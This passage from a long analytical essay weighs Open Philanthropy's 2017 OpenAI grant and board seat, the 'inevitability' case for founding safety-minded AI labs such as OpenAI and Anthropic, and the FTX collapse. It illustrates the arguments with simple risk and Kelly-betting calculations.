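Karnofsky served on OpenAI's board for about four and a half years. During that time, in 2019, OpenAI's leaders created a for-profit company under the control of the nonprofit's board. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever told the journalist Piper that they did this because they had "reached the limits" of what a nonprofit could raise. The board kept its legal authority, but OpenAI now depended on investors who could supply billions.

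Karnofsky resigned from the board in the fall of 2021, citing a potential conflict because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to launch Anthropic, a competitor that she and her brother had founded with other former OpenAI staff. Its founders had announced the company in May, so the conflict lasted for months before he left. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined the board that September.

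Loeber infers that Karnofsky chose Toner for a permanent seat. A commenter on the timeline disagrees, writing that the arrangement covered only three years and had long expired, so Karnofsky could recommend a successor but not appoint one. Karnofsky's recollection fits the commenter's account better. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said Open Philanthropy got the seat "for a few years", at an early and crucial time for OpenAI's governance.

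Three directors left between January and July 2023, and the remaining six could not agree on replacements. The six were Sutskever, Toner, chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, Adam D'Angelo of the website Quora, and technology executive Tasha McCauley. On November 17 the board fired Altman and removed Brockman as a director. Firing Altman required four of the six votes, so without his and Brockman's, it needed all four of the others, including Toner's.

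| Date | OpenAI's directors | Current or former Open Philanthropy staff |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | Altman, Brockman, Chris Clark, Karnofsky, Musk, Sutskever | Karnofsky |
| End of 2021 | Nine people | Toner |
| Before the firing in November 2023 | Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever, Toner | Toner |
| Just after Altman's return | D'Angelo, Lawrence Summers, Bret Taylor | None |

The board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Toner later said that "outright lying" had made it impossible to trust him, according to Lawler (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member explains why they fired Sam Altman*. Some later testimony supports the directors' complaint. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her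 the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Murati did not believe this was true.

The new board did not accept Toner and McCauley's account of events. It hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust rather than to worries about the safety of OpenAI's products.

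Whatever their reasons, four of the six directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not keep the company running without the people who wanted him back. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and within five days Altman was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. Altman later rejoined the board (Fan and Nguyen 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*).

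Elon Musk, another early donor, also failed to hold OpenAI to its original nonprofit form. He sued over its move away from that form, and a jury rejected his claim in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

### Did the grant speed OpenAI up?

Serious critics of the grant ask whether OpenAI would have moved more slowly, or on worse terms, without the $30 million. Few of them dispute that OpenAI would have existed anyway, which is the point defenders often begin with. That point is clearly right, since OpenAI was already more than a year old when it received the grant.

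The 3% figure makes the grant look smaller than it was because it compares the grant with money pledged, not money received. By Legum's account, Musk, OpenAI's most famous backer, gave about $38 million in the early years, which is close to Open Philanthropy's $30 million. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, a quarter of its expenses. Its total spending was about $32 million, and $10 million would have covered nearly a third of that.

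One defender of the grant, who reviewed correspondence from 2016 and spoke to Karnofsky, thinks that without it OpenAI would probably have raised its next round and created the for-profit company sooner, or its other donors would have given more. The grant equaled about one year's spending at the 2017 rate, and spending was rising, so on this account the for-profit company might have appeared up to a year earlier. If so, the grant kept OpenAI a pure nonprofit for longer, which is nearly the opposite of what critics fear.

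A critic answered that research is too unpredictable for this, comparing it to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with perhaps a 1% chance each time of a result impressive enough to attract large investors. On those invented numbers, a laboratory with $100 million has a 63% chance of at least one such result, and another $30 million raises the chance to 73%. But a laboratory with $1 billion is almost certain to succeed anyway, so the extra money makes almost no difference. The size of the grant's effect therefore depends on how much of the pledged billion OpenAI could actually have called on. The defender, who had sat on the board of another AI laboratory, also thought the urn comparison was wrong, because investors there had put in money on the strength of a good story and modest milestones.

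The endorsement may have mattered more than the money. Another defender of the grant guessed that people who joined OpenAI out of concern for humanity's long-term future had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. The grant did not cause most of them to join, but if Open Philanthropy's approval accounted for even 2% of that effect, it would have brought advanced AI forward by four days to three weeks.

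People who agreed on such a figure could still disagree about the grant. The second defender argued that making OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment would be well worth speeding up the race by 0.001%, but conceded that the real speed-up was probably far greater. A critic thought that a speed-up of 0.1% would do more harm than the extra 5% did good, but was unsure enough to be talked out of this view. Over ten years, 0.001% is less than an hour and 0.1% is about four days. The guess of four days to three weeks is therefore more than either was ready to accept for the 5%, although the defender might well have accepted a larger speed-up than 0.001%. With estimates this loose, nobody can say with much confidence whether the grant did good or harm.

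### Did safety gain anything?

Even the 5% is a guess, and there is little evidence of any benefit. Defenders say Karnofsky kept safety and governance on the agenda and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. There are also secondhand reports that the partnership led to real improvements that confidentiality agreements keep people from describing. These reports may be true, but they are weak evidence in a public argument because nobody can examine the improvements.

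Some defenders pointed to OpenAI's July 2023 promise to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to alignment research over four years. If the company's computing power grew fourfold each year, that amount would be less than 0.1% of the total by 2027. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. The promise also came almost two years after Karnofsky had left, and nobody has shown that the grant contributed to it. Amodei and Christiano, who cared a lot about safety, were at OpenAI before Open Philanthropy arrived, so a fair estimate of the grant's benefit has to exclude the work they would have done anyway.

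The benefits to Open Philanthropy itself are easier to believe in. Its executive director spent four years inside one of the world's most important AI laboratories and presumably learned a lot. Whether this was worth $30 million depends on what else the money could have bought. One critic calculated that it would have funded an organization with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2017 budget for about a decade. That comparison is weaker than it seems, because Open Philanthropy had far more money than it was spending on AI safety and could have funded both.

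Karnofsky defended the grant in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview. He called OpenAI's overall effect on the world "highly debatable" but did not accept that it was negative, and he said that taking part in its early decisions had been important. His account deserves attention because he was there, but it also warrants some caution because his wife, by his own disclosure, owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

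Since then he has become less confident in the kind of influence the grant was meant to buy. In July 2025, when he worked at Anthropic, he said in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that he had once been "really into" unusual governance structures, partly because little else in AI safety seemed clearly good. He still thought them worth trying, but now saw them as a big risk that could provoke a backlash. He also said that most work on AI has a high chance of doing harm, approaching 50%. Anyone who held that view in 2017 would have had to weigh a substantial risk of harm when assessing the grant.

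### The grant and the seat, judged separately

Whether the grant was an error depends on the assumption that strengthening OpenAI would do no harm. That assumption was doubtful in 2017, as Hoffman showed, and the staff should have addressed it in their published case.

It is much less clear that including the harm would have changed the decision. The money may have sped OpenAI up slightly or delayed its turn to investors. The endorsement probably did speed it up, by an amount nobody can measure. But the grant also offered a real chance to influence and learn from a laboratory Open Philanthropy had correctly identified as important, for a sum it could easily afford. A careful person weighing all this fairly might have declined, but could also reasonably have gone ahead. The model was shaky, and it was uncertain from the start whether the grant would do more good than harm. That uncertainty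 is not enough to call the grant an error, but it does mean the staff had no good basis for describing general support as likely to be beneficial.

The choice of Karnofsky to fill the seat is harder to defend. He lived with two of OpenAI's researchers and was about to marry into the family of one of them, which made him badly placed to oversee the laboratory. If those researchers quarreled with the management or left for a rival, he would have to take sides or step down. Nobody in 2017 could have predicted Anthropic, but Open Philanthropy's staff knew about the ties and published them, and they could have sent a colleague or an outside expert instead. OpenAI may have offered the seat only because its leaders knew and trusted Karnofsky, and Open Philanthropy did count its informal relationships with OpenAI's staff as an advantage. If so, Open Philanthropy should have asked whether someone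 chosen for his closeness to the laboratory could also oversee it. Toner's later arrival on the board limited the damage.

Critics also blame Open Philanthropy for giving up its board seat. One supporter of the original grant wrote that losing it "killed all value of this deal". But if the arrangement ran for only three years, Open Philanthropy had no seat to defend in 2023. It also had sympathetic directors on the board without holding a seat. Loeber notes that Toner and McCauley both advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group funded mostly by Open Philanthropy, and complains that this gave one circle too much influence over a board of six. One more sympathetic director might have prevented the deadlock over new members, but probably would not have kept Altman out, since the staff and the largest investor wanted him back.

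The crisis is weak evidence about whether the grant was a good decision. The day after the firing, prediction markets showed a real chance that Altman would stay out, and at least one supporter still thought the grant looked like a good bet. If he had stayed out, many of the people who now call the grant a failure of governance would probably call it a success.

Open Philanthropy had a better occasion to reconsider in 2020, when its deeper review was due, a year after OpenAI created its for-profit company. By then the staff could see that OpenAI needed more money from investors than any donor could give, and could ask what a seat on the nonprofit's board was still worth. They had already written down the right question, which was whether OpenAI was a positive force or was becoming one with their help. An answer published that year would have shown what they believed before ChatGPT, Anthropic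 and Sam Altman's firing, and would be better evidence about the grant than anything its defenders and critics have written since.

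## Did the case for founding safety-minded AI companies rest on sound assumptions?

Open Philanthropy's grant supported a laboratory that already existed. The founders of OpenAI and its rivals took a larger risk, because they set out to build the technology they feared. Most of them relied on the inevitability argument, which holds that someone will build a dangerous technology anyway, so it is better that careful people build it. They made this argument without numbers, and in their early emails and statements they said little about how a new competitor would affect the speed of the others.

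### What the argument requires

If AI is coming anyway, founding a careful company in order to lead the field lowers existential risk only when

gain in the chance that a careful company leads × risk removed if one does > risk added by a faster race

Suppose a new company has a 25% chance of leading the field, and a careful leader would cut the risk of catastrophe by four percentage points, from 20% to 16%. Founding the company then removes one point of risk on average. But the company also attracts investors and gives its rivals a reason to hurry, which leaves everyone less time to make the technology safe. The company reduces risk overall if the lost time adds half a point, but increases it if the lost time adds two. If every value in that range is equally likely, the lost time adds 1.25 points on average, and the company does slightly more harm than good.

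If each lost year adds one point of risk, then an added risk of half a point to two points means the company brings advanced AI forward by six months to two years. That is within the range a defender of the OpenAI grant guessed for how much the safety-minded people who joined OpenAI sped up its arrival.

Even if AI is certain to arrive, that does not settle the right-hand side of the inequality, because joining in could still make it arrive in 2030 instead of 2035. Someone who reasons that joining in does no harm because nobody can stop AI has overlooked the effect on timing.

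The left-hand side is easy to overstate because founders tend to count their own chance of winning instead of how much they raise the chance that some careful company wins. Suppose a careful newcomer joins three rivals, and all four companies are then equally likely to lead.

| The three rivals | Chance that a careless company leads | Risk removed | Net benefit, if the faster race costs 0.5 to 2 points |
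|---|---|---|---|
| All careless | falls from 100% to 75% | 1 point | +0.5 to −1 |
| One careless, two careful | falls from 33% to 25% | 0.33 points | −0.17 to −1.67 |
| All careful | stays at zero | none | −0.5 to −2 |

The newcomer has a 25% chance of leading in every row. But in the middle row, it mostly takes the lead from companies that would have been careful anyway, so the benefit no longer outweighs even the smallest harm.

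A company can also reduce risk without leading the field, by doing research that its rivals use or by persuading governments to regulate. That benefit also counts in favour of founding one, and the defence of Anthropic relies on it heavily.

### From MIRI to Anthropic

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was soon planning how to build a safe AI, and in 2001 his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described the design features that a benevolent, or "Friendly", AI would need.

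By 2013 MIRI's mission statement included building a smarter-than-human intelligence itself, "as necessary". MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) describes this wording as a compromise between Yudkowsky, who usually spoke of MIRI or a group like it building the AI, and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, who hoped it wouldn't have to. Muehlhauser thought superintelligence was "probably inevitable" unless a global catastrophe halted science first. If so, almost everything people do for the far future would have its effect by changing how superintelligence turned out. He said the most dubious step in the argument was the claim that Friendly AI research was the best way to improve that outcome, and he conceded that few people gave a nonprofit much chance of building AI first.

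Yudkowsky was blunter that October, when he met with Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said that civilization was not handling the problem and probably wouldn't, "so our mission: just go do it." He added that the AI didn't have to come from "MIRI's basement", but it had to come from a project that cared about safety from the start, far more than any existing one. Muehlhauser thought the fastest route to powerful AI was probably a "massive kluge of machine learning", so a group building carefully would start at a disadvantage. MIRI therefore had almost no chance of leading the race, but as a few mathematicians without large computers, its staff also added little to it through their own research.

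Shane Legg, who had heard Yudkowsky speak in 2000, co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis. Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel, whose venture fund became an early investor. Legg was worried about AI from the start. In 2011 he called it the "number 1 risk for this century", according to NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*. He told TIME that he used to bring up its dangers to see how people reacted, since many found the subject "completely bonkers". Shortly before founding DeepMind, Legg suggested in an online comment that a parent company could back several teams and develop safety ideas in the background. Once one team got close, the company would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

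Hassabis hoped to manage the danger by gathering the best developers into one team, according to *Book review*, which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*. This is the only version of the inevitability argument in which the harm from racing is close to zero, because there are no rivals. But the plan required everyone else with enough talent and money to stay out. Google bought DeepMind for about $500 million and agreed to set up a safety and ethics board. Elon Musk and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, heard its plans, and later backed OpenAI.

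*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* records the reasoning behind OpenAI. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". Since it would probably happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed making safety "a first-class requirement" and having five people decide how to use the technology for the good of the world. In November he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released anything that might endanger humanity.

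Altman had therefore thought about how a careful company would behave. The emails contain much less about how its rivals would respond, though they did so at once. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff "massive counteroffers", and suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Ten weeks later Musk wrote that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and asked for "a high sense of urgency". He added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". If every company follows that rule, each will move faster than its rivals' actual progress requires.

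Musk and Altman also received a warning. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name the published emails omit, told Musk that giving away OpenAI's research might make the world more dangerous, and pointed to an essay the blogger Scott Alexander had published six days after the launch. Ilya Sutskever replied that the company would share less as it got closer to building AI, but that openness was right for now, partly because it helped with recruiting. His answer about openness was reasonable, but neither he nor Musk addressed whether another laboratory would speed up the field.

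Of the three companies, OpenAI had the weakest founding case. DeepMind, the rival it meant to beat, already had founders who feared AI and an agreement on an ethics board, so replacing it as leader could not remove much risk of an accident. The best defence is that Altman and Musk feared an accident less than a single company controlling the technology. Musk wrote that DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy", and a second laboratory does address that danger. But Altman assumed that distributing AI widely was also the safest option, and gave no reason in the emails to think that competition would leave enough time for caution. The argument was an error because a careful person could have seen in 2015 that this was doubtful, especially since the founders expected to bid against Google for researchers.

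One commenter thinks Altman saw a chance to gain power and took it, rather than making a mistake. If so, his email to Musk was a pitch, and a better estimate would not have stopped him.

Amodei wanted stronger models partly so that he could study how to make them safe. In 2019, while at OpenAI, he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model capable of "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". He also argued that nobody knew what artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human mental abilities, would look like, so researchers should practice on systems that presented some of the same difficulties. Anthropic took this further by building a general-purpose assistant to align. Its first paper, "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment", said that earlier researchers had lacked capable general-purpose models to work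 on, and that it was now time to "tackle alignment directly".

To study systems similar to the leaders', Anthropic only needed to stay close to them, not win the race. Its founders had two other advantages over OpenAI's. The race was already under way in 2021, so a new competitor would probably speed it up less. Anthropic's founders had also worked at OpenAI, the company they hoped to improve on, so they had better grounds for thinking they would behave differently.

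### When "someone else" is a colleague

Richard Ngo, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, published two retrospectives in August 2026 on how people who feared AI came to speed it up. In a pattern he calls "jumping down the slippery slope", people think an outcome is so inevitable that their own contribution hardly matters, and by acting on that belief they do much to bring it about. His main example is Altman's email. Another is the 2017 grant, which by his estimate made up more than a fifth of the donations OpenAI ever received, far more than its share of the pledged money.

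The second retrospective, Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), follows safety researchers at the three leading companies. At OpenAI, Amodei pushed to make GPT-2 and then GPT-3 much larger, arguing in part that safety research needed stronger models. Amodei, Paul Christiano and others developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. They saw it as a step toward supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. A colleague, John Schulman, then led work on WebGPT, a model that could look things up online. He argued that it was a safety project because a model that can check facts may be more honest. ChatGPT, which one researcher from the team described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", grew out of this work.

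DeepMind paid little attention to language models until Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, arrived from OpenAI. In 2020 he helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led the training of a successor with human feedback. Hassabis had expected that method to fail because it "seemed too easy".

The companies' employees could all say that if they didn't do this work, someone else would, but Ngo observes that the "someone else" was usually another safety researcher making the same argument. Suppose three groups would each have built a chatbot if the other two had held back. Each can truthfully say that its own absence would have changed nothing, yet together they caused the result. A calculation that takes everyone else's behavior as fixed assigns no responsibility to any of them. It also leaves out the possibility of an agreement to wait, which was more realistic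 for a few dozen people who knew each other than for the whole industry.

Christiano disputes part of this history. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo cites OpenAI's tests in reply, in which raters preferred a model trained with human feedback to a model over a hundred times larger that was trained only on examples. This is strong evidence that human feedback mattered, although another researcher pointed out to Ngo that the smaller model had learned to please those particular raters.

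Another argument was that speeding up was good. If researchers hold back, unused computing power and easy improvements pile up, and someone may later exploit them all at once. Using up this "overhang" early would make later progress slower and less dangerous. Christiano made this case for both human feedback and investment in AI agents. If he is right, a faster race could do no net harm or even reduce the danger, and a careful company would be worth founding even if it had no chance of leading.

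Ngo replies that the overhang argument works only if some other input remains scarce. Safety-minded people have found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment, and even visas for AI researchers, so it is hard to say what would slow progress later. Many of them now think that AI could soon improve its own software very quickly without more hardware, and if so, using up the hardware early would offer little protection. Gradual progress may still give governments time to react, so this does not refute every overhang argument. But people who relied on the argument needed to say which input they expected to stay scarce, and few did.

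Ngo argues that people who set out to advance safety faster than capabilities did the opposite, and should not be trusted with more power until they explain why. He does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. The history supports fairly well his claim that they advanced capabilities faster than safety. One commenter offered a more forgiving explanation than self-deception, arguing that capabilities were much easier to advance and that no available strategy would have given a far better ratio of safety to capabilities progress. Ngo has a stake in his conclusion because he now works on the kind of theoretical research he recommends. He also acknowledges that when he reread an old post critical of OpenAI, he found he had voted it down, probably because he feared alienating the company.

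### Would MIRI's way have been better?

Ngo thinks donors should have given MIRI much more. Wei Dai, who had debated MIRI's strategy for two decades, replied that its strategy was also poor. He wrote that a larger grant in 2016 would have paid a small team, with perhaps one philosopher, to try to build a self-improving Friendly AI. Ngo questioned whether MIRI still planned this in 2016, and replied that its plan at least "failed gracefully". The first step was to understand how intelligent agents work, and the researchers failed at that step before building anything dangerous.

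Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, had already argued that people could have recognized at the time that MIRI's plan to build Friendly AI was bad. A small team could never be confident that it had found every hidden problem, so a cautious team would never switch the AI on, which made the project pointless, and only a reckless one would. Success would also have given a few people enormous power that most of the world would not have trusted them with. Dai also argued that MIRI's example predictably encouraged DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race.

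A commenter who took MIRI's side, partly as devil's advocate, replied that its supporters had always thought the plan very bad and every alternative worse, so listing the plan's faults proves little. Dai preferred to delay AI and use methods such as embryo selection to raise a generation of more capable researchers. The commenter doubted this would help, because more geniuses would probably also speed up dangerous research. Another commenter, who had spent years around MIRI's staff, remembered the plan as mostly research, building a field and improving the judgment of important decision makers.

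The commenter who defended MIRI also distinguished its plan to build an AI from its efforts to warn people about AI. Legg's path to DeepMind began with a talk and an introduction to an investor, neither of which required MIRI to build anything. That distinction weakens Dai's last argument, but it doesn't resolve the dilemma that the plan to build was either pointless or reckless. People raised similar doubts at the time. *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013) argued from the history of philosophy that a future team was very unlikely to correctly and completely answer every philosophical question it would need to settle. The plan to build was an error by the standards of 2013, though a minor one. Ngo's defence is right about the research, but a plan whose research fails harmlessly can still spread an exciting idea to people with more money.

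### The case for having Anthropic

Without Anthropic, much of its money and many of its engineers would probably have gone to other AI companies. Defenders argue that a replacement company would have done less safety research. Even Ngo credits Anthropic with valuable early work on what happens inside AI models, and with holding back its Claude chatbot before ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI released a chatbot anyway, which also helps the defenders' case. But OpenAI was founded in the name of safety too, so the episode is poor evidence about what a careless industry would have done.

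Anthropic may also have influenced its rivals. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied precautions to its models' dangerous abilities, and Google DeepMind published a comparable framework eight months later. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a 2026 reply to Ngo, notes that the leading companies' commitments had different thresholds and that Anthropic's example did little to restrain Musk's xAI. Its author thinks the companies would have needed a common test and a promise to pause together, and suspects that safety advocates lacked the power to get such an agreement.

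The same reply shows how close the competition was. In July 2024 Meta's freely downloadable Llama 3.1 was one point behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a capabilities index kept by the research group Epoch AI. A year later xAI's Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3. If one leading company had stopped then, others would soon have taken its place. But the followers could learn from what the leaders had built, so the narrow gap is weak evidence of how long they would have taken if the leaders had never started.

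The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith accepted most of the critics' premises and joined Anthropic anyway. Explaining the decision in late 2025 as he left Open Philanthropy, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at a double-digit percentage. He thought Anthropic itself might play an important part in the catastrophe, and that nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. In his view, the only viable justification for trying to build it is that someone else may do so instead.

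He still judged Anthropic's expected effect to be positive, though he was "less sure than I'd like to be". A leading AI company can share credible evidence of danger and support regulation in ways that outsiders can't, and the industry seemed worse to him without Anthropic. His decision did not depend entirely on that judgment, because he thought a person could do good inside a company that did harm on balance, and he expected to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. This reasoning works better for an employee than for a founder, because a new company may greatly change the speed of the AI race, while one more philosopher barely affects it.

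Research and influence don't require Anthropic to lead, so the objection that it only takes the lead from other careful companies doesn't apply to them. If they remove one point of risk whoever wins, adding the 0.33 points in the middle row of the table brings the total reduction in risk to 1.33 points, slightly more than the average increase of 1.25. The defence then succeeds, but modest changes to any of the guesses would reverse that result.

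A company might also get most of these benefits by staying just behind the leading companies, while adding less to the race. Anthropic's leaders apparently planned to do this at first. Ngo complains that Amodei never discussed the plan publicly, which made it hard for employees and outsiders to object when the company changed course. The 2026 reply to Ngo describes the plan as a "quasi-commitment" that Anthropic abandoned in June 2024. The strongest version of the defence therefore fits Anthropic's original plan better than its later conduct.

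### Anthropic's promises in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. The inevitability argument supports this decision because a company that stops alone lets its rivals take the lead. But the argument also depends on a careful company in the lead behaving differently from a careless one, and willingness to stop was among the clearest differences. If dropping the commitments halves the four-point benefit of having Anthropic in front, a 25% chance of leading has an expected benefit of only half a point, which equals the lowest estimate of the harm from a faster race.

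On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". By its newsletter's count, more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. They accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organizers also cited the February decision. The signers included the physicist Max Tegmark, a longtime advocate of AI safety, and people who want AI to advance faster.

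Anyone who accepts the inevitability argument will see no contradiction in building a technology while warning against it. The complaint about the withdrawn commitment is more serious, because outsiders could have used that commitment to check whether Anthropic was as careful as its founders claimed. The number of signatures measures how widely people distrust the company, but not whether the world would be safer without it.

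Twelve days later, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

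The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay. Anthropic does not lose the full six weeks because smaller-scale research continues. If a year of extra preparation reduces risk by one percentage point, three days reduce it by less than a hundredth of a point.

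Critics can say this estimate suggests that a careful company near the front of the field can gain very little time by slowing down alone. Defenders can answer that if Anthropic's pause hardly slows the field, its presence may hardly speed the field up. The defenders' inference is weaker, because postponing one training run is a small change compared with five years of competing for customers, researchers and investment. Even so, Anthropic did slow down somewhat without an incident forcing it to, which is at least the kind of behavior its founders had promised.

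These events do not make founding Anthropic an error. In 2021 its founders could reasonably expect to do safety research that others would neglect, and to add only modestly to a race that had already started. Their most doubtful assumption was that their company would withstand the commercial pressure they had watched change OpenAI from inside. Taking that pressure seriously would have lowered the expected benefit, perhaps below zero, but would not clearly have reversed the decision. Anthropic's later move to the front of the race is harder to justify on the original argument, because it abandoned the plan that limited how much the company would add to the race.

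### How to find out what would have happened

Internal company records would be the most useful evidence. Musk's lawsuit made OpenAI's early emails public, and similar records from Google could show its planned spending on language models before Irving arrived, before ChatGPT appeared, and afterwards. If planned spending jumped each time, the safety-minded companies sped up the race. If Google had already budgeted for the same growth, they mattered less. Hao argues that only OpenAI could have produced the rush to build huge language models. Ngo thinks falling computing costs would eventually have led to such models anyway, so the records would need to show how many years sooner they arrived because of OpenAI.

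Anthropic's February withdrawal is a natural test of its influence on rivals. If other companies relax their own commitments and cite Anthropic's decision internally, they were probably keeping to a higher standard because of its earlier example. If they keep their commitments, they probably had other reasons for making them. Anthropic's January training date offers a similar test, since rivals may either match the six-week delay or use it to get ahead.

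Research is harder to assess. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all trained assistants with human feedback within a short period, but these were not independent discoveries, because Irving and Amodei had carried ideas and experience from one company to another. The close timing therefore doesn't show that each company's contribution was replaceable. A better measure is how long an unconnected group took to reach the same result without access to the first group's work. Historians could apply this measure to safety methods, which count in a company's favor, and to advances in capabilities, which may count against it.

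Some of the evidence is missing because people chose not to publish their ideas. A researcher told Ngo in a reply that in early 2023 his small group had discussed how language models were limited by having nowhere to work through a problem, as people do with pen and paper. The group saw that fixing this would make the models more capable, so it published nothing and turned to other work. It later had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Such decisions leave no papers or products, so finding out how often they happened will require asking the people who made them.

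## What did the collapse of FTX show about betting and about dependence on one donor?

Anthropic's largest early investor was Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research. He said he was making money to give most of it away, and 80,000 Hours described him in 2022 as the biggest source of funding committed to effective altruist projects. FTX collapsed that November with $8 billion of its customers' money missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and he is serving a 25-year sentence.

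Two estimates proved wrong when FTX collapsed. Bankman-Fried believed that a donor should take far larger financial risks than other people, and much of the effective altruism movement believed that his money would keep coming. The fraud needs separate treatment, because a person can hold the first belief without stealing.

### Why a donor might take more risk

Most people would rather have $1 billion for certain than a 10% chance of $15 billion, because the extra $14 billion would buy little more that was useful to them. A donor runs out of useful ways to spend money much more slowly, since there are always more people to help, so the gamble's higher average payoff of $1.5 billion matters more. *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* records that Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours used roughly this example to introduce an interview with Bankman-Fried, and called the high-risk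 approach "totally rational but rarely seen".

The argument depends on how quickly the donor runs out of good projects. Suppose each doubling of the money multiplies the good it does by the same factor. The gamble is better if that factor is 2, but the certain billion is better if it is below about 1.8. Defenders of the interview point out that in it Wiblin said only that a donor would "kind of" want to be neutral about risk, and Bankman-Fried did not claim to be completely neutral.

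Bankman-Fried went further in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, published by Conversations with Tyler as *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022). Cowen asked whether a Benthamite, someone who judges actions by the total happiness they produce, should be neutral about risks to social welfare. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and asked whether he would keep playing.

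Bankman-Fried accepted the game with two caveats. The second Earth would have to be somewhere humanity would not otherwise have settled, and in real life he would want to know how anyone could be sure of the odds. Cowen objected that repeated play would almost certainly leave nothing. Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had been his girlfriend, described the same attitude at his trial. According to The Block's *Inside the trial*, she testified that he called himself "truly risk neutral" and would flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails if heads made the world more than twice as good.

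Cowen's game is about welfare, but FTX was betting money. Someone can be risk-neutral about welfare and still be careful with money if the second billion does less good than the first. So the interview doesn't show that Bankman-Fried's theory required him to gamble his fortune. For that, he also had to believe that extra billions would do almost as much good as the ones he already had. He did tell Cowen that he could see billions of dollars a year "spent extremely effectively".

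### Ten rounds of double or nothing

Suppose a donor repeatedly stakes everything on a bet that doubles the money 51% of the time and loses it all otherwise. Average wealth is 0.51 × 2, or 1.02 times the starting sum, after one round and 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22 times, after ten. But the donor has money left only if they win all ten rounds, and the probability of that is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12%. The average is above the starting sum only because roughly one donor in 840 ends up with 1,024 times as much.

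The Kelly rule, named after the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly, limits each stake so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run. If f is the fraction of wealth staked each time, the growth rate per round of this bet is

0.51 × ln(1 + f) + 0.49 × ln(1 − f)

The long-run growth rate is highest when f is 0.51 − 0.49, or 2%. It falls to roughly zero when the gambler stakes about 4%, and a gambler who stakes more than that will probably get poorer over time, even though every bet is favorable.

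| | Stake everything | Stake 2% each round |
|---|---|---|
| Average wealth after 10 rounds | 1.22 times the start | 1.004 times the start |
| Chance of having anything left after 10 rounds | 0.12% | 100% |
| Typical wealth after 1,000 rounds | nothing | 1.22 times the start |

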